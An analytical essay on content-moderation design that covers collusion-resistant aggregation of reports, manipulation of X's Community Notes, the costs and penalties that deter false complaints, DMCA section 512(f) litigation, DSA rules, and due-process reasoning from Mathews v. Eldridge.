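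Suppose Ann, Bob and Cem each judge the same 100 posts. Ann and Bob agree on 90 of them, and Cem agrees with them on half of those. On the other ten, Cem sides with each of them five times. The majority vote matches Ann and Bob on 95 posts each, and Cem on 55. In the next round, Cem's tie-breaking votes on those ten posts count as little better than coin tosses, so Cem's estimated accuracy falls to just over 50% and Cem's votes soon carry almost no weight.

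But Ann and Bob could be two accounts belonging to one liar, who judged the posts at random and changed a few answers to look natural, and Cem could have been right about all 100. The answers would be the same, and the method would still trust the liar.

The method goes wrong here because it assumes that, given the true answer, one person's mistakes don't depend on another's. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey, identifies this as the key assumption. Many later methods kept it, according to *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026). The assumption is reasonable for paid workers who never meet, but not for people who coordinate their reports.

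### One trusted rater

*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, 2011) showed that a platform can identify abusive posts if it knows just one rater who is right more than half the time, even if it doesn't know exactly how accurate that rater is.

For every pair of posts, the algorithm compares how many raters gave both the same verdict with how many gave them different ones. Two abusive posts tend to receive matching verdicts, and so do two acceptable ones. The algorithm then uses linear algebra to find the main pattern in these comparisons and split the posts into two groups. The split doesn't show which group is abusive, so the algorithm chooses the labeling that agrees better with the trusted rater.

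A rater who is right with probability ψ has a competence of (2ψ − 1)². That is 0.64 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.04 for one who is right 60% of the time. A rater who is always wrong has a competence of 1, because the platform can reverse every answer they give. Attackers who act separately therefore do the most harm by voting at random, which gives them a competence of 0.

Ghosh and her colleagues prove an upper limit on the share of posts that the algorithm gets wrong. This limit falls as the number of raters and posts grows, but colluding raters raise it by

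6 × colluders / (honest raters × their average competence).

With 1,000 honest raters whose average competence is 0.25, ten colluders raise the guaranteed upper limit on the algorithm's error rate by 24 percentage points, and 42 make the guarantee useless. The algorithm may do much better than its guarantee. In simulations with 100 raters and 1,000 posts, its error rate quickly fell to a few per cent as competence rose, but none of the simulated raters colluded.

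Another approach is to remove the colluders. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, look at how often each pair of raters agrees. Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time should agree on about 68% of yes-or-no questions, so a pair that agrees on 98% stands out. Their algorithm identifies raters whose agreement doesn't fit the pattern for independent people, then merges those raters' answers into a single vote.

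It still needs a trusted rater, or an honest majority, to determine which group is suspicious. It also assumes that attackers don't see the honest answers. Sharing the same unusual mistakes is better evidence of collusion than high agreement, because two excellent raters will also agree almost every time.

### Earning trust and spending it

Platforms can also check some reports themselves and use the results to learn whom to trust. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm called Detective that does this. Each day it chooses a few stories for an expert to check, favouring those that are likely to be false and likely to spread. It then uses the expert's answers to update its estimates of how often each user flags false stories and how often they leave true ones unflagged.

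A platform that always relies on its best current estimates of users' accuracy may never find its most accurate users. Suppose it knows that one user is right 51% of the time, while another is equally likely to be always right or always wrong. Its estimate for the second user is 50%, so it might follow the first user forever and never find out whether the second is always right. Detective instead draws a random value from the plausible range for each user's accuracy, so it sometimes tests users whose accuracy is still uncertain.

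Tschiatschek and colleagues simulated news spreading through a real Facebook network of 4,039 people. Detective performed nearly as well as an imaginary system given every right answer, even when most of the users were spammers. But those spammers were wrong about everything 90% of the time. Users who are so consistently wrong are easy to identify and even useful, since the platform can learn to treat their reports as evidence of the opposite.

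A competent attacker would spend months reporting obvious spam correctly and then use the accumulated trust against one target. One version of Ghosh's algorithm weights each rater by log(ψ / (1 − ψ)), where ψ is the rater's accuracy, so an account that is right 95% of the time has about seven times the weight of one that is right 60% of the time. Ghosh and her colleagues prove that a few patient attackers can't decide an outcome if enough competent honest people rate the same post. That condition may not hold for a small account, whose post might have 40 honest viewers and 30 hired ones.

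A reader gave a similar warning to Haselton, whose 2011 proposal for handling reports appears below. The reader said an organised group could take over the technology site Slashdot if its first members posted clever comments on neutral subjects until they became moderators, then promoted the next wave of members, and only later started voting on the subject they cared about.

A platform can make this attack less effective by estimating accuracy separately for each kind of complaint, so that reporting obvious spam gives an account no extra influence over complaints about political arguments. It can also cap the accuracy it assigns to any account. With a cap of 80%, the attacker has about 3.4 times the weight of the ordinary rater instead of seven times. The cap loses some information from real experts, but a reviewer can recover most of it by looking at the evidence they supply.

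### Agreement between people who usually disagree

X has to solve the same problem in Community Notes, which combines ratings rather than reports. Volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note only if people with different viewpoints rate it well. Meta uses a similar algorithm.

The central formula predicts how user *u* will rate note *n*:

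rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the average across all ratings, i_u measures how generous the user is, and i_n is the note's helpfulness score. The last term, the user's viewpoint multiplied by the note's slant, accounts for support from people who agree with the note's politics. The algorithm finds the values that best fit millions of ratings, with a penalty for extreme values. X normally shows a note if i_n exceeds 0.40.

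The idea can be shown on a graph that places raters from left to right by viewpoint and plots their ratings as heights. The slope of the best-fitting line is the note's slant, and the line's height in the middle determines the note's score. If 500 people on one side all say "helpful" and 20 on the other all say "not helpful", the line crosses the middle roughly halfway up. It would do the same with 5,000 supporters, so one side can't win just by having more raters.

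An attacker can get round this by posing as both sides. In *Gaming Consensus*, a collaboration between Stanford and X, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes to acquire a chosen viewpoint. Their viewpoints ended up spread across much of the range. The researchers calculated that fewer than ten ratings from suitable accounts could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The figure was 7.0% when they used only the viewpoints that the simulated accounts had reached. They estimated that ten such ratings would cost $30.50, mostly for phone plans to verify the accounts.

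A "not helpful" rating has been found to occasionally raise a note's score. This happens when an extreme rater on the same side as the others marks the note down, which makes the line fitted to the ratings steeper and raises it at the midpoint between the two sides.

These calculations cover only the central formula and leave out X's other protections, which include checks for groups of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes. Because of the research, X also added a check that recalculates a note's score using only ratings it asked volunteers for, and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them about, so if X asks 1% of volunteers about a note, an attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts.

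Attackers can also try to suppress a note. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings. When about 20% of raters conspired against helpful notes with one slant, the algorithm published none of those notes and treated the others normally. With more polarised raters, 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. X tries to exclude unreliable raters by checking whether they usually agree with the final outcome, but this stops working once there are enough attackers to change the outcome.

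That check may affect honest people too. In September 2022, X began basing volunteers' right to write notes on how well their ratings matched the outcome. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved towards the centre. They interpret this as people learning to vote with the majority. Elon Musk bought the company the following month, which could also have changed who took part and how they voted. But existing users shifted more than new ones, as the researchers' explanation predicts. They propose weighting people by how consistent their ratings are after allowing for their viewpoint, so that a reliable dissenter keeps some influence.

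According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X changed the system again in late 2025 by adding a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. This should help notes appear sooner, but it could also make manipulation easier if the other protections don't compensate.

When opposed groups report the same target, their agreement is a useful warning sign. If all the reports against a journalist come from one political camp, their number should count for little. But requiring agreement between opposed groups before acting would be a mistake, because people who enjoy seeing a minority harassed won't agree that the harassment breaks the rules. Agreement can also be unreliable, since two hostile majorities may agree to silence the same atheist.

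### Detecting coordination

Platforms look for signs that reports have a common origin. Forty reports within two minutes suggest that people followed a shared link or that a program sent the reports. Identical wording suggests a template, and a shared phone or internet connection suggests one operator. Facebook told Kayser-Bril that it had invested significantly in detecting coordinated or automated reporting.

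Each sign has innocent explanations. A school or a family may share an internet connection, and reports naturally arrive together after a post becomes popular. Different wording is no longer much evidence that reports are independent, since a chatbot can write 40 versions of the same accusation.

Honest people also coordinate their reports. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023) describes earlier research on Taylor Swift fans who organised to report pornographic deepfakes of her on X, and on Chinese fans who organised to report criticism of celebrities. The two campaigns could look the same in a log of times and accounts, so somebody has to look at the reported posts to tell them apart.

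Zhang and her colleagues also interviewed 25 people who had recently flagged posts. Most came from marginalised groups, whom the researchers favoured because they face more abuse. Many saw flagging as a shared duty, since everyone benefits when others help keep a site clean. Someone with this attitude may well ask friends to report a threat. The interviews can't show how common this motive is, but a study of Yahoo Answers, *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015), found that human inspectors usually upheld users' reports, although Yahoo didn't penalise false ones at the time.

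Suppose 1,000 posts each receive a sudden burst of reports, and 50 of the bursts are malicious. A detector that flags 90% of the malicious bursts and 20% of the genuine ones will flag 45 malicious bursts and 190 genuine ones, so about four-fifths of the flagged bursts concern real abuse. If the platform discards all the flagged bursts, it ignores 190 victims, many of whom had asked friends for help.

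An AI moderator should merge a coordinated group of reports into one. Coordination shows that the reports depend on each other, which reduces their combined weight, but it doesn't show that they are false. One report is still enough to get the post reviewed.

### Letting reports start a review without deciding it

The platform can also ignore the number of reports when deciding a complaint. Haselton's *Crowdsourcing the Censors* proposed a version for Facebook in which reports would only trigger a vote by randomly chosen volunteers. If 200 members of a campaign were in a pool of 20,000 volunteers, a jury of 100 would include one of them on average. They would need to make up a large part of the pool to gain real influence, however many reports they filed.

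A language model can replace the jury. It should receive the post, the rule and any evidence, but not the number of people who complained. This seems the best arrangement for posts that contain all the relevant facts. If a model can look at one of The Dog Book's pictures of dogs, it is irrelevant whether the picture received four reports of sexual content or 400.

Attackers still choose what the platform reviews, however. Suppose a reviewer wrongly removes 1% of acceptable posts and examines one post 400 times, once for each report. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful removal is

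1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 98.2%.

If the reviewer always gives the same answer about the same post, the chance stays at 1%. A real model is somewhere in between, since it repeats some mistakes every time and makes others at random. The solution is to review the post once and apply that answer to later reports, unless someone edits the post, the rule changes, or a report includes new evidence.

This doesn't help if the 400 reports concern 400 different posts by the same person. The platform can then expect to remove about four posts wrongly, which may be enough to close the account if the platform counts strikes. If the errors are independent, there is again a 98.2% chance of at least one. The error rate will also be higher than average, because attackers will pick posts that are easy to misjudge, such as satire, medical pictures or quotations of someone else's abuse. At an error rate of 10% on such posts,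 the target would lose about 40 posts.

A second model could confirm each removal before it happens. If each model is wrong on 1% of posts and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one post in 10,000, and the chance of any wrongful removal among the 400 falls to about 4%. But Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.56 among leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. At that correlation, both models would be wrong on about 0.56% of posts, and the chance of any wrongful removal among the 400 would be about 90%. Their tests involved choosing the better of two answers, so the correlation may be different in moderation, but using another company's model doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models, but the small models made many more mistakes.

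The platform should therefore also consider the reports against an account together. If the same group of people has reported 400 posts and the first 50 reviews found nothing wrong, the platform should give their next report lower priority and check any removal based on it more carefully. It can use the weights from past accuracy to decide which posts to review first without letting them affect the verdict, so an attacker who has earned a high weight gains only an earlier review.

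Ignoring the number of reports works less well when the facts lie outside the post. If 30 customers say that a bakery account took their deposits and never delivered a cake, the account's photographs of cakes can't confirm or refute it. An adjudicator who treated the 30 complaints as one would lose important evidence. The adjudicator should weigh the reports by how many separate facts they contain, such as payments from different bank accounts on different dates, since two reports with receipts may be stronger evidence than 30 without.

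## Penalties, deposits and limits on who may complain

Anyone can send 400 false reports about pictures of dogs, because each report is free and the sender will probably never be punished. A platform can discourage this by penalising lies, charging for complaints or restricting who may file them. But these measures also put off honest people, sometimes more than they put off liars.

### What a lie is worth

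Someone who cares only about money will file a false complaint if

chance of success × gain > cost of filing + chance of being caught × penalty.

Suppose a client offers a ban seller $1,000 to get a rival's account removed. A false complaint costs nothing to file and has a 50% chance of success and a 5% chance of being caught. Before any penalty, it earns the seller $500 on average. The penalty must exceed $10,000 to make the complaint unprofitable, because the seller would pay it only 5% of the time.

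Platforms mostly penalise liars by closing their accounts. YouTube says it terminates tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse its copyright tools. But a banned liar can buy a new account, which Selvam and colleagues estimated cost about $3 on X. Even if the platform banned the seller's account after every complaint, the seller would spend $3 to earn $500. With a 5% chance of being caught each time, an account lasts 20 complaints on average and earns $10,000, so a ban would deter the seller only if a new account cost more than that.

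Better judgement reduces the penalty a platform needs:

| Chance of success | Chance of being caught | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | $10,000 |
| 50% | 25% | $2,000 |
| 10% | 5% | $2,000 |
| 10% | 25% | $400 |

Cutting a liar's chance of success to a fifth has the same effect as catching five times as many liars. Moderators can do both by checking upload dates or asking for original files, so heavy penalties are a poor substitute for looking at the evidence.

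The same calculation applies to a respondent considering lying, except that a false denial can be profitable even if the platform eventually rejects it. For example, a counterfeiter who earns $300 a day makes $4,200 by delaying a removal for two weeks.

Not everybody calculates like this. A jealous former partner may care much more about hurting the target than about $1,000, and many people have no idea how likely they are to be caught. The formula best fits professionals, who also have the most spare accounts.

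### Suing over a false notice

In the US, a liar may face more than the loss of an account, because section 512(f) of the DMCA makes anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a copyright notice or counter-notice liable for damages, including costs and lawyers' fees, to the people it injures. Goldman (2025), in *Copyright Battles Over City Council Videos*, describes a case in which the court accepted three kinds of loss as enough for a trial: the uploader's spending on a website to host the removed videos, a consultant to prepare counter-notices, and lawyers.

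It is hard to prove what the sender knew. In *Lenz v. Universal*, Stephanie Lenz had posted a short video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song, and Universal Music had got YouTube to remove it. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a notice. But it required only a sincere belief that the use was unlawful, even if that belief was unreasonable. Eric Goldman, a law professor, predicted at the time that senders would escape liability by testifying that they had thought about fair use and decided it probably didn't apply.

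A Massachusetts case decided in August 2026 went much as Goldman predicted. Channel 781 News, a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, posted clips of local government meetings on YouTube. The clips came from recordings by Waltham Community Access Corporation (WCAC), which runs the city's public access channel. In September 2023, WCAC sent three notices against 15 of the clips. YouTube removed the clips and temporarily disabled the group's whole channel, days before a local election.

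Channel 781 sued under section 512(f). Goldman, in *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*, quotes the court's account of how WCAC prepared its notices. An employee, Chris Wangler, read an email and watched a YouTube video about fair use. He concluded that some of Channel 781's videos might be fair use, but not those that reproduced WCAC's footage without editing or commentary. WCAC then sent notices only against the latter.

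The court decided that no reasonable jury could find that WCAC had failed to consider fair use or had lacked a sincere belief. It accepted that Wangler's analysis may have been deficient. It also held that any wish by WCAC to censor Channel 781 would be irrelevant. In a footnote, it disagreed with another court that had treated carelessness as enough for liability.

EFF, which represented Channel 781, plans to appeal. *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (Gedlu, 2026) sets out its objections. EFF says Wangler ignored several facts that favoured fair use, such as the shortness of the clips and the factual nature of a public meeting, and gave little or no weight to whether the clips harmed any market for the recordings. It argues that a belief should have to be reasonable as well as sincere, because otherwise considering fair use becomes a formality. It also doubts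 that WCAC was sincere. There was evidence that WCAC disliked the political use of its footage, and it sent the notices shortly after Channel 781 posted a campaign statement by the mayor that WCAC had put online by mistake.

The court's reading fits the word "knowingly" and spares people who make mistakes from a penalty meant for liars. If Wangler believed what he wrote, WCAC's complaint was at worst a mistake rather than a lie. But a liar can create a record of sincerity by watching a short video and writing an email. EFF's test would catch more of these people. It would also expose a photographer who honestly misjudges fair use to the other side's legal bills, even though judges themselves disagree about fair use. Capping the damages for sincere but unreasonable notices would reduce that risk and still give senders a reason to be careful.

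Respondents can lose under section 512(f) too. In October 2025, a Florida court ruled against a Shopify seller who had sworn in a counter-notice that his listing for a book of survival projects was removed by mistake. He had relied on his suppliers' word that the sales were lawful, which the court called wilful blindness. The copyright owner had to sue to keep the listing from being restored, so its legal fees counted as an injury. The seller's inquiries don't seem much worse than Wangler's, but two cases from different courts aren't enough to show that judges are harder on respondents.

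Goldman calls the Florida ruling a rare win and lists dozens of failed claims, including one whose plaintiff had to pay the defence $91,000. In September 2026, a Texas court held that section 512(f) allows only damages, not orders to stop sending notices. The same month, an Oregon court let a claim over suspended Etsy and Shopify shops continue, but ruled that section 512(f) displaced the shop owner's separate claim for business interference.

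Anyone who sues must also find the filer, who may be using a false name in another country. If one false notice in 2,000 led to a successful lawsuit, damages would have to exceed $1 million to cancel out the ban seller's $500.

### Suspending people who misuse the system

Under Article 23 of the EU's DSA, platforms must stop processing notices or appeals from people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" ones, even without a lawsuit. The suspension must follow a warning and last for a reasonable period. Platforms must consider the number of unfounded submissions, their share of the person's total, the seriousness of the misuse and, where possible, the person's intention. Respondents who often post manifestly illegal content also face suspension.

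According to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), the company usually sends a written warning first when someone misuses its notice system. If the misuse continues, it closes the person's notices unread for up to six months. In the first half of 2025, Google imposed 67 such suspensions and received nearly 1.7 million legal notices about Maps, Play, Shopping, YouTube and advertisements.

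Google was much more willing to suspend people who appealed. On Google Shopping alone, it suspended 40,355 users from appealing because they had filed unfounded appeals. Yet it reversed about 73% of the Shopping appeals it decided in the same period. Both figures could be right, since a few merchants may send the same hopeless appeal every day. But a service that gets so many first decisions wrong should be slow to conclude that people are misusing appeals.

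The imbalance extends beyond Google. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the reports of very large platforms for the second half of 2025 and found 438 suspensions for unfounded notices and 1,654,304 for unfounded appeals. YouTube accounted for 1,516,915 of the suspensions for appeals. That figure may count appeals instead of people, because Google said in an earlier report that YouTube didn't restrict users' appeals but had left 114,362 appeals about advertisements unprocessed. Without YouTube, there were still more than 300 suspensions over appeals for every one over notices.

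Part of the reason is probably that an appeal comes from a known account, while a claimant can send each notice from a new email address. The word "manifestly" also limits Article 23 to notices that anyone can see are baseless, such as a complaint that a dog is pornographic. A notice backed by a forged web page with an earlier date looks valid, so Article 23 is likely to catch cranks but not professionals who forge their evidence.

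Losing a case is also weak evidence of misuse. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that platforms overturned about 30% of the decisions users contested, so many people who appeal are right. If a platform wrongly rejects 30% of good appeals and suspends anyone who loses three in a row, it will suspend 2.7% of the honest people who appeal three times, assuming the errors are independent. If a model repeats the same mistake about somebody's dialect or line of business, the share could be close to 30%.

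Waiting for a pattern does help when the platform looks for lies instead of losses. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claimants are liars, and a check identifies half of the liars but wrongly flags 1% of the honest claimants. If the platform penalised everyone flagged, it would penalise 50 liars and 99 honest people. If it waited until checks of two separate complaints had flagged the same person, it would penalise 25 liars and about one honest person. This calculation again assumes that errors are independent, and the method works only if liars use the same identity twice.

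### Trusted flaggers

Article 22 of the DSA rewards reliable claimants instead of penalising bad ones. A national regulator can name an organisation a trusted flagger if it has expertise, works carefully and is independent of the platforms. Platforms must handle its notices first, though they still decide whether each one is right. The regulator can withdraw the status if the organisation sends too many poor notices.

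That status works like a bond because the organisation can lose it. A child protection charity that has spent years earning it would lose far more from one lie than the owner of a $3 account would.

Google reported that trusted flaggers sent only 22 of the 741,820 legal notices that YouTube received in the first half of 2025. Frightened claimants might benefit most from using a trusted flagger, because the organisation can check the evidence and file in its own name. The organisation would need money to do this for more than a few claimants.

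### Restricting the tools

YouTube's copyright tools show what happens to abuse when access becomes harder. The figures for late 2023 break down the tenfold gap in suspected abuse between the public webform and the more restricted tools:

| Tool | Who can use it | Likely false ownership claims | Otherwise invalid requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public webform | Any logged-in user | 6.17% | 6.48% |
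| Copyright Match Tool | Channels that earn money through YouTube's partner programme, and people who have made a valid removal request | 0.96% | 4.04% |
| Enterprise Webform | Content ID partners and a few others | 0.00% | 1.34% |

Vetting probably explains part of the gap, since it excludes people who have made bad requests and gives the rest access they can lose. The tools' design also matters. The Copyright Match Tool searches for copies of a user's videos, so a liar who wants to remove a rival's original video may find nothing to report. A film studio with thousands of real copies to remove also has less reason to invent a claim than a stranger with a grudge.

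Reviewers may also trust established companies too readily, but that alone should reduce lies and mistakes by similar amounts. Between the webform and the Match Tool, likely lies fell by 84% and other invalid requests by only 38%, so something about the tool or its users seems to reduce lying in particular. To learn how much of the drop is due to vetting, YouTube could have reviewers check random requests from every tool without knowing which tool each came from. It could also open the Match Tool to a random group of new users and measure how often they lied.

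All these rates count only the abuse that YouTube's reviewers detected. A false complaint that the reviewers believe counts as a valid removal, and an honest artist who fills in the form badly may count as an abuser.

A lower rate of abuse doesn't always mean less harm. A false webform request usually affects one video or a handful, but YouTube says a bad reference file in Content ID can affect thousands. In one case, a news channel uploaded public domain footage of a Mars rover, which led to claims against NASA's own channel. If one reference file in 1,000 is bad and each bad file hits 1,000 videos, every 1,000 files produce 1,000 wrong claims. A thousand webform requests with a 6% rate of abuse would produce about 60, even if every abusive request succeeded. That is a good reason to vet the people who use Content ID and to keep checking them afterwards, since approved partners have lied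 before, as the $23 million royalties fraud showed.

These restrictions disadvantage small rightsholders. Only 7,626 rightsholders have access to Content ID, according to TorrentFreak, while 295,531 used the webform in 2025. Rightsholders can use the webform to remove a copy but not to collect its advertising revenue. YouTube had paid rightsholders more than $12 billion through Content ID by the end of 2024. A musician without access can go through a service provider that has it. According to YouTube's report for the second half of 2022, a record of valid requests is the main sign that an applicant is ready for a stronger tool, and rejected applicants can try again after 90 days.

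Such a record costs no money, which makes it fairer than an entry fee, but it doesn't help someone whose work is spreading today and who won't have a record until next year. A patient liar can also build one. Vetting can accept liars while rejecting the people they harm. The Indian creators say this happened when Meta gave scammers its copyright tool and refused it to a creator they were robbing. A better arrangement would let new claimants use the stronger tool for a few works at a time, and raise the limit as their claims pass checks.

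### A fee that the winner gets back

Charging for a challenge does not necessarily discourage it. Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, found that people will pay if the remedy works and the loser covers the fee.

In a laboratory game, 148 students played as platforms and as creators, switching roles every five rounds. The platform player had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. Answering "yes" stood for taking content down and took 4 of the creator's 10 tokens. Each wrong "no" added ten percentage points to the risk that the platform player would lose everything earned in those five rounds, but wrongful removals did not add to that risk.

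Creators had 30 seconds to study the maze and could challenge the answer for 2 tokens, but the challenge had only a 25% chance of taking effect. Even then, the platform player could refuse to change the answer. For about half the students, the second part of the game included an outside adjudicator, to whom creators could appeal for 5 tokens if their challenge had failed. Creators who won got 8 tokens as compensation and recovered the 4 they had lost to the removal.

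| | No outside adjudicator | Outside adjudicator |
|---|---|---|
| Removals that creators challenged | 12% | 44% |
| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |
| Average earnings of platform players per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
| Average earnings of creators per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

The payments explain why the fee didn't stop people with a good case. A creator who challenges and then goes to the adjudicator spends 7 tokens. Winning brings in 12, for a profit of 5, and losing brings in nothing. Leaving aside the chance that the first challenge succeeds, going ahead pays if

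5 × *p* > 7 × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the chance of winning. That means *p* must exceed 7/12, or about 58%. Somebody who knows they are in the wrong can expect to lose all 7 tokens.

Most of the improvement came from the adjudicator correcting mistakes, not from better decisions by the platform players. The players became more accurate on easy mazes, from 61% to 74%, but not on difficult ones. The adjudicator was a computer program that was always right, so a real one would help less. Fiala and Husovec did not offer a free outside adjudicator, so the game didn't measure how many good cases the fee discouraged. Nobody played the claimant, so it also didn't test whether fees would reduce false complaints.

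### Asking for effort instead of money

A platform can also require effort from people who complain. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested this on r/pics, a Reddit community with over 29 million members, where volunteer moderators decide appeals from banned users.

Over four months in 2022, 880 banned users appealed. The researchers randomly sent 438 appeals straight to the moderators. The other 442 users had to fill in a form before the moderators saw their appeals. The form asked them to copy the reason for the ban, explain the rule in their own words, describe what they had done and say what they would do differently. They also had to pick which of five comments the community should allow. Half of those who finished took less than five minutes.

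Only 131 people, or 30%, completed the form. Moderators granted 42 appeals from the group that got the form and 48 from the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the people who had written abusive appeals, 8.7% finished the form, compared with 32.7% of the rest. Users whose first message resembled successful past appeals were more likely to finish.

The form cut the moderators' reading by 70% and apparently did little harm to people with a good case, but the experiment was too small to be sure. The share of appeals granted fell from 11.0% to 9.5%, and the margin of error runs from a fall of about 5.5 percentage points to a rise of about 2.5. The form may therefore have stopped up to half of the appeals that moderators would have granted. Atreja and colleagues warn that the form may have been harder for people whose first language isn't English.

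The questions also suit a guilty person who wants a second chance, but someone who broke no rule can't say what they would do differently. A form for disputed complaints should include questions about facts, such as when the respondent made the video and who else was there.

The experiment ended a few months before ChatGPT appeared. A chatbot can now write all the answers, including the expressions of regret, so such a form probably discourages professional liars much less. Asking for the unedited recording is a better test, because a liar has to forge what an honest creator may be able to find in two minutes.

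### Which costs fall harder on liars

A deposit is money that a party gets back unless they lose. Suppose that in the ban seller's case, honest claimants win 90% of the time and liars win 50%. Each rule below costs a liar $500 on average, which cancels the expected gain from the lie. The last row assumes that the platform catches 5% of liars and wrongly convicts one honest claimant in 1,000.

| Rule | Amount | Average cost to a liar | Average cost to an honest claimant |
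|---|---|---|---|
| Fee that nobody gets back | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Deposit that the loser forfeits | $1,000 | $500 | $100 |
| Penalty for a proven lie | $10,000 | $500 | $10 |

A platform can't collect a $10,000 penalty from someone using a false name, even if the penalty looks like the best option. It already holds the money from a deposit. But the deposit's advantage depends on the adjudicator ruling against liars more often than against honest claimants. If both groups won half their cases, the deposit would cost them the same.

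The main objection to deposits is also not visible in the averages. An honest claimant who has $300 in the bank can't put down $1,000, however likely they are to get it back. Someone whose intimate picture has been posted shouldn't have to find even $20 while strangers are looking at it. A ban seller with a rich client can treat the deposit as a business expense. High deposits for everyone would therefore prevent many poor people from complaining without stopping some of the worst liars.

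Much smaller deposits can stop mass reporting, because the cost grows with the number of false reports. Atreja and colleagues mention MetaFilter, an online community that charged new members $5 and made them wait before posting, conditions that people who fitted in were willing to accept. A $5 deposit on each of 400 false reports would cost $2,000 if they all failed, twice what The Dog Book's extortionist said a client was paying. Somebody reporting a single scam would risk only $5, but that is enough to put most people off. The platform could leave the first few reports free and ask for a deposit only from accounts whose reports keep failing. An attacker could spread the reports over more accounts, but would then have to buy those accounts.

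Burdens other than money also fall unevenly. Having to reveal a home address in a counter-notice is harder on a frightened person than on a liar, who can invent one. The threat of losing an account is far worse for a musician who has spent ten years building one than for somebody with 50 spares. Delay hurts an impostor's victim, who loses customers every day, but it also hurts an extortionist who needs a quick ban to frighten the target.

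Requirements work best when they burden liars more than honest people. Honest people can usually hand over an original file or let the platform check a login record more easily than liars can. Giving the platform a verified identity, which it keeps from the other party, is little burden to an honest person who trusts the platform, and it makes later penalties harder to escape. A charity could file the complaint for people who can't pay or are afraid to give their names. Fiala and Husovec suggest something similar for creators whose content is worth less than the cost of a challenge.

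Respondents need gentler payment rules because they didn't choose to be in the dispute. Otherwise, a claimant could cost a rival $1,000 in deposits just by filing a complaint. The first reply should be free, and a deposit makes sense only if the respondent loses a review and wants another. The penalty for a proven lie should be the same on both sides. At present, a respondent who disputes a claim on YouTube can get a strike against their channel, while a claimant who lets a bad claim expire usually loses only the claim.

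## Notice, reasons, a chance to reply, and what happens meanwhile

Before a platform penalises the bakery's account holder for forging a lease, it should tell the holder what it suspects and wait for an answer. The holder may lie, or may truthfully explain that the landlord retyped the lease after a flood. Notice of the accusation, a chance to reply and reasons for the decision are the core of what US lawyers call due process. This takes time, and the platform has to decide what happens to the account in the meantime.

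### How much procedure a case deserves

In 1972, a state agency wrote to a disabled worker named Eldridge that it had tentatively decided he was no longer disabled. The letter gave reasons and offered him time to send more information. Eldridge replied that the agency had misdescribed his condition and already had enough evidence of his disability. The agency ended his benefits anyway. He sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing first.

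Eldridge lost in the US Supreme Court. Justice Powell (1976) wrote in *Mathews v. Eldridge* that the procedure a person is due depends on three factors. The first is how much the person stands to lose. The second is the risk that the existing procedure leads to the wrong answer, and how much additional procedure would reduce that risk. The third is the government's interest, including the cost of the additional procedure.

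Eldridge could have been seriously harmed by a mistake, because a worker whose benefits were wrongly stopped could wait more than a year for a final decision. But he would have received all the missed payments if he had eventually won, and disability benefits, unlike welfare, didn't depend on financial need. The risk of error seemed modest because disability decisions relied mostly on doctors' reports. Powell contrasted them with welfare decisions, which often depend on whether a witness is truthful. An earlier ruling had called written submissions "a wholly unsatisfactory basis for decision" in such cases.

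That is awkward for platforms, which decide disputes between possible liars almost entirely in writing. A hearing lets the judge ask follow-up questions, but a platform can do that in a chat window. Watching the parties speak probably wouldn't help much, because people are bad at detecting lies.

Courts don't turn the three factors into arithmetic, but a rough version is useful. Additional procedure is worthwhile if

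reduction in the chance of error × harm of an error > cost of the procedure.

The table applies this to a chance to reply before the platform acts. All the figures are invented.

| | Removed comment | Blocked video that earns income | Deleted 20-year-old account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of a wrongful removal | $0.50 | $600 | $20,000 |
| Chance of error without a reply | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of error with a reply | 6% | 4% | 0.5% |
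| Average harm that the reply prevents | $0.02 | $36 | $300 |

Suppose a model can read a reply for 5 cents and a person can do it for $15. The comment isn't worth either expense, so the platform can remove it at once and let the author object later. The video is worth paying for both, partly because nobody can pay its owner back as the government would have paid Eldridge. A blocked video shows no advertisements, so YouTube has no revenue from it to hand over. The account holds two decades of photographs and contacts, and $300 would pay for a person to spend several hours on the case.

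A few comments are worth much more than 50 cents, such as one that is the only public evidence of a crime. Powell wrote that procedure should fit typical cases, not the rare exceptions. A platform can do that and still give exceptional cases a quick way to reach a reviewer.

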